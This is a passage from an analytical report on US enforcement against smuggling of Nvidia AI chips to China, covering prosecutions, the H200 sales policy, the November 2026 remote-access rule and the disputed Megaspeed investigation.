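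The cases are a poor guide to total smuggling. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up four of them to get roughly $974 million. But the sum mixes different things: servers that allegedly reached China in the New York case, the whole value of Lui's alleged scheme, completed and failed exports in the Houston case, and payments received in the Tampa case. It also leaves out the ALX Solutions case and anything Company-1 diverted outside those few weeks in 2025.

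Charges cover only smuggling that someone detected and prosecutors chose to pursue. Agents found the New Jersey warehouse because of a tip, and a more discreet ring might have gone undetected. Some of the pallets there came from a second vendor, in Massachusetts, that prosecutors had not charged. Other cases may have stalled before they reached a prosecutor. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source as saying that cases "died inside Commerce", and that investigators there turned to the FBI.

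Charges also come well after the alleged conduct. Lui's alleged sales ended about two years before his arrest, so the run of indictments in 2026 is weak evidence of whether smuggling rose or fell that year. Smuggling appears to have reached newer hardware. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

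Nvidia argues that smuggling cannot work at scale. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", partly because the company does not support or repair restricted products. The Houston case alone is consistent with this, since it involved 7,000 chips and leading AI companies train their models on hundreds of thousands. The New York case is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's claim. If the allegations are right, a single buyer got half a billion dollars' worth of servers into China in under a month.

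Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, agrees that schemes like the Houston one are unlikely to supply the largest clusters. But he says a few thousand chips could be useful to research institutions or military users, who often run simulations on smaller systems, so even a modest smuggling ring that goes undetected could meet their needs.

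## Have chip sales to China and the Megaspeed dispute weakened enforcement?

Chip sales to China and the Megaspeed dispute have probably both weakened enforcement to some degree, but for different reasons. The decision to allow some sales gives smugglers no legal excuse, and prosecutors have kept bringing cases since. But it makes it harder to convince a jury or a judge that the smuggling did serious harm. The Megaspeed dispute is more worrying because it concerns whether the Commerce Department held back from acting against a large suspected smuggler. The claim that Nvidia got the investigation stopped is unproven, though the department's long delay in restricting Megaspeed is documented.

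### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the October 2023 export-control thresholds. This effectively banned the sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

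Trump went further on 8 December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Trump called the payment a tariff. Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, stayed off limits.

BIS put this into practice in January 2026. It had previously reviewed applications to send such chips to China with a presumption of denial, but under the new rule it would consider the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The rule required, among other conditions, that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips and that a seller send China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers.

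It is unclear how many chips BIS has licensed for China or how many Nvidia has delivered, and the best figure is in dollars. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. In the Houston smuggling case, Hao Global's larger order from Lenovo averaged about $23,000 per GPU. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips, compared with about 7,000 in the whole Houston scheme. Licensed buyers may have paid quite different prices, so this estimate is rough.

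Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and at the time its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Nvidia could afford to lose these sales because the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter.

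### The rule of November 2026

By contrast, BIS's rule on remote access, made public on 16 November 2026, tightened policy. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page document with two main parts.

The first part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

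The second part deals with rented computing power. Export law mostly applies when an item moves. A Chinese company that rents time on GPUs in a Malaysian data centre can train a model without any chip entering China, so there would be no smuggling to prosecute. The rule restricts the supply of chips to overseas data centres to stop companies headquartered in "countries of concern" from training advanced models this way. Data centres and chip exporters must also check who owns or controls their customers.

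BIS used its powers under ECRA to skip the usual public comment period. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Commerce as "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Whatever the motive, the rule closes a gap, but BIS will have to process many more licence applications and investigate the ownership of many more foreign companies.

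### Why later permission does not excuse earlier smuggling

The H200 is the clearest example of the tension in the policy, since Trump approved its sale on the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper.

This changes little legally, because the law at the time of the export applies. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which prosecutors accused a company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during an arms embargo. President Roosevelt had lifted the embargo before the indictment, but the Court held that the government could still prosecute offences committed while it was in force.

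Chip smugglers have a weaker argument than Curtiss-Wright had, because the H200 still requires a licence. BIS changed only how it reviews applications. Anyone who hid a Chinese buyer, as Hsu did, would still be exporting without a licence to a customer BIS had not approved.

The request for White House records in the Houston case is the only known attempt to use the policy change in court. It delayed the prosecution, even though Judge Hoyt eventually withdrew his order.

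The policy may matter more at sentencing. Federal guidelines let a judge consider how far an export violation threatened US security. A defendant can now point out that the president judged the same model of chip safe enough to sell. Prosecutors can reply that an approved sale comes with a known buyer, testing and a ban on military use, while a smuggled chip could go to anyone. That reply seems right for the H200, but to accept it, a judge would have to see the buyer as more of a danger than the chip, after the government spent three years treating the chip itself as the danger.

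### Do licensed sales help or hurt enforcement?

The main argument for licensed sales is that they make chip exports easier to control. If Chinese companies can buy H200s legally, fewer of them need smugglers, and BIS learns who the buyers are. Agents could then concentrate on newer chips and on buyers that would never get a licence.

This argument has some merit, but licensing does the least to reduce smuggling by the most dangerous customers. Military laboratories and blacklisted companies can't get approval, so they still have to smuggle chips. As Heim pointed out about the Houston scheme, such users may need only a few thousand. Approved buyers could also resell chips inside China, where US officials rely on China's commerce ministry to arrange end-use checks.

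Legal sales also make smuggled chips harder to identify. Before December 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was almost certainly contraband. Now investigators would have to show that the particular chip did not come from a licensed shipment. They can use serial numbers to do this, though the New York defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies.

Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, legal supply no longer draws customers away from smugglers, but defence lawyers can still cite the policy that allowed legal sales.

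The prosecution record is somewhat reassuring, because Trump's approval of H200 sales to China evidently did not stop prosecutors from bringing smuggling cases. They announced two of the five major cases, including the largest, after the approval. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under Trump. The five major cases account for 13 people and one company, so the sixth must involve the remaining defendants.

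These cases can't show whether the approval has made smugglers bolder, because the exports took place before it. The indictments in Taiwan over B300 servers are consistent with smugglers moving on to chips that remain banned, but that is only one case, and smugglers would probably have wanted the newest hardware anyway.

The two departments also claim an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, but they do not say which years or cases they compared. Biden's BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so the size of the increase probably depends heavily on the period chosen.

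### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of routing chips to China, runs data centres and was a major Nvidia customer. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges against it are public.

The dispute is about how the US government handled the case. On 9 November 2026 The New York Times reported that Commerce had stopped its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the agents running it. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the Times account, which relies largely on unnamed officials. The departments issued their joint statement a week later, partly to correct what they called "inaccurate information".

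| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officials inspect the site and interview its chief executive | Joint statement |
| August 2025 | Teter emails BIS agents and says Kessler gave Nvidia permission to contact them about the case | New York Times |
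| Late 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | New York Times |
| Some time after the June inspection | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement; New York Times |

The two accounts agree that Commerce built the case and Justice then took charge of it. They disagree about why the case moved and whether Nvidia influenced the move. The departments do not mention Teter's email or a pause, and they do not specify which reports were inaccurate.

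The most suspicious detail is the alleged mention of Kessler, the head of BIS. BIS had asked Nvidia for evidence in this case, so the agents who received an email naming him could easily see it as pressure. Stanciuc writes that some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. Companies often contact BIS, however, and Nvidia says it does so routinely.

Other details point the other way. The agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to a Commerce official. The work also seems to have continued for some time after Teter wrote in August, since the opening of the Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), dates the sudden halt to late in the year. The request to pause came from the Justice Department,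 which must eventually take over a case for it to end in criminal charges.

It would be less normal for BIS agents to stop work altogether, because in the chip cases that reached court they kept investigating alongside the FBI and prosecutors. One possible explanation is that the Justice Department wanted to protect the case from any problem Teter's email had created. If so, Nvidia's contact would have disrupted the investigation without anyone intending to shield Megaspeed.

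Teter has since given his own account to two House committees, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). He told them on 2 December that he contacted BIS after learning that the Singaporean authorities had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. He said he wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information, and that he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to blacklist the company or discouraged it from doing so.

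A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised Nvidia to contact the investigators beforehand. That wording does not rule out an informal conversation that Teter took as permission. Kessler's testimony and the full emails would help show whether one took place.

On 3 December, CBS News published broader allegations about Commerce investigators turning to the FBI. Dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", as reported in Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

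If the CBS account is right, it complicates the Times account, because a case may have moved to the Justice Department because agents wanted to save it. Enforcement at Commerce would also have been weaker than the run of indictments suggests, since those indictments came from the cases that survived.

Singapore's government also complains that it received "limited information or assistance" after asking the United States for help in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker. Prosecutors sometimes withhold evidence from foreign partners to protect a case. But US officials needed Singapore's cooperation for the June inspection and may need it again to reach witnesses and records there.

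### The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed

On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts its access to US technology. The listing came about 17 months after the inspection and two weeks after the Times report. This timing is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the email, because the dates are undisputed and the decision did not depend on a criminal case. BIS has often restricted a company while prosecutors were still working on a case.

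Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the Treasury, State and Defense departments had urged Commerce for months to blacklist Megaspeed. "Commerce has the pen", Bessent said on 13 November. Three days later Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it". A White House official has since told Newsweek that the president has complete confidence in Lutnick.

Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard other agencies on such a matter, and that the department should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began. His second point may go too far, because an early listing can prompt a suspect to destroy evidence. But that reason to wait had mostly disappeared by the end of June 2025, because officials had already inspected the site and interviewed the chief executive.

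Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, but that list binds only Nvidia. An Entity List entry would also have covered other US suppliers and warned resellers. Commerce could still argue that a listing was less urgent once Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Bessent's account also leaves it unclear why State, Defense and the Treasury did not force a vote if all three wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List. An interagency committee chaired by Commerce decides on additions to the list by majority vote, and all three departments can take part.

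Some Democrats suggest a financial motive. Lutnick used to run the investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald, and in 2025 he transferred his stake to trusts for his adult children. The firm held about $310 million in Nvidia shares at the end of March 2026, according to the office of Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the firm to ask whether, if media reports that he blocked the listing were accurate, Lutnick had compromised national security to make money for his family. The shareholding is a reason to investigate, but it does not show why Lutnick acted as he did. On 2 December Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked the department's inspector general to look into conflicts of interest involving Nvidia (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration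 Conflicts*, 2026).

### Congress steps in

Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, another House Democrat, asked the most pointed questions about the investigation itself in a letter to Lutnick dated 19 November. They asked whether Kessler had authorised Teter's contact, whether Nvidia had learned anything confidential about evidence, targets or penalties, whether Lutnick had discussed Megaspeed with the company, and when and why BIS had stopped work. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) gives 1 December as the deadline for written answers. There was no sign of a public reply in the days after the deadline.

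Republicans are also seeking answers. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Nvidia and Commerce for briefings by 2 December, and Mast has requested information about export licences, Megaspeed and an affiliate called Speedmatrix.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia had previously stressed that building data centres from smuggled products was impractical.

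Huang was more guarded about Megaspeed. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that the company was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. These statements are about what Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed diverted chips without Nvidia's knowledge. They also don't explain why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after BIS asked for its records.

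*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening statement of the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, who raised remote access as well as smuggling. The difference between the two could be important for Megaspeed. If its chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers rented them, prosecutors might struggle to show an illegal export, because the rule on remote use came only in November 2026. If the chips themselves went to China without a licence, the case would resemble the others.

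Lutnick is due to testify to the same committee on 17 December, and it has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear. Democrats will be able to issue their own subpoenas when they take control of both chambers in January. Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that oversees Commerce's budget, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. A broad cut could also reduce funding for BIS's agents.
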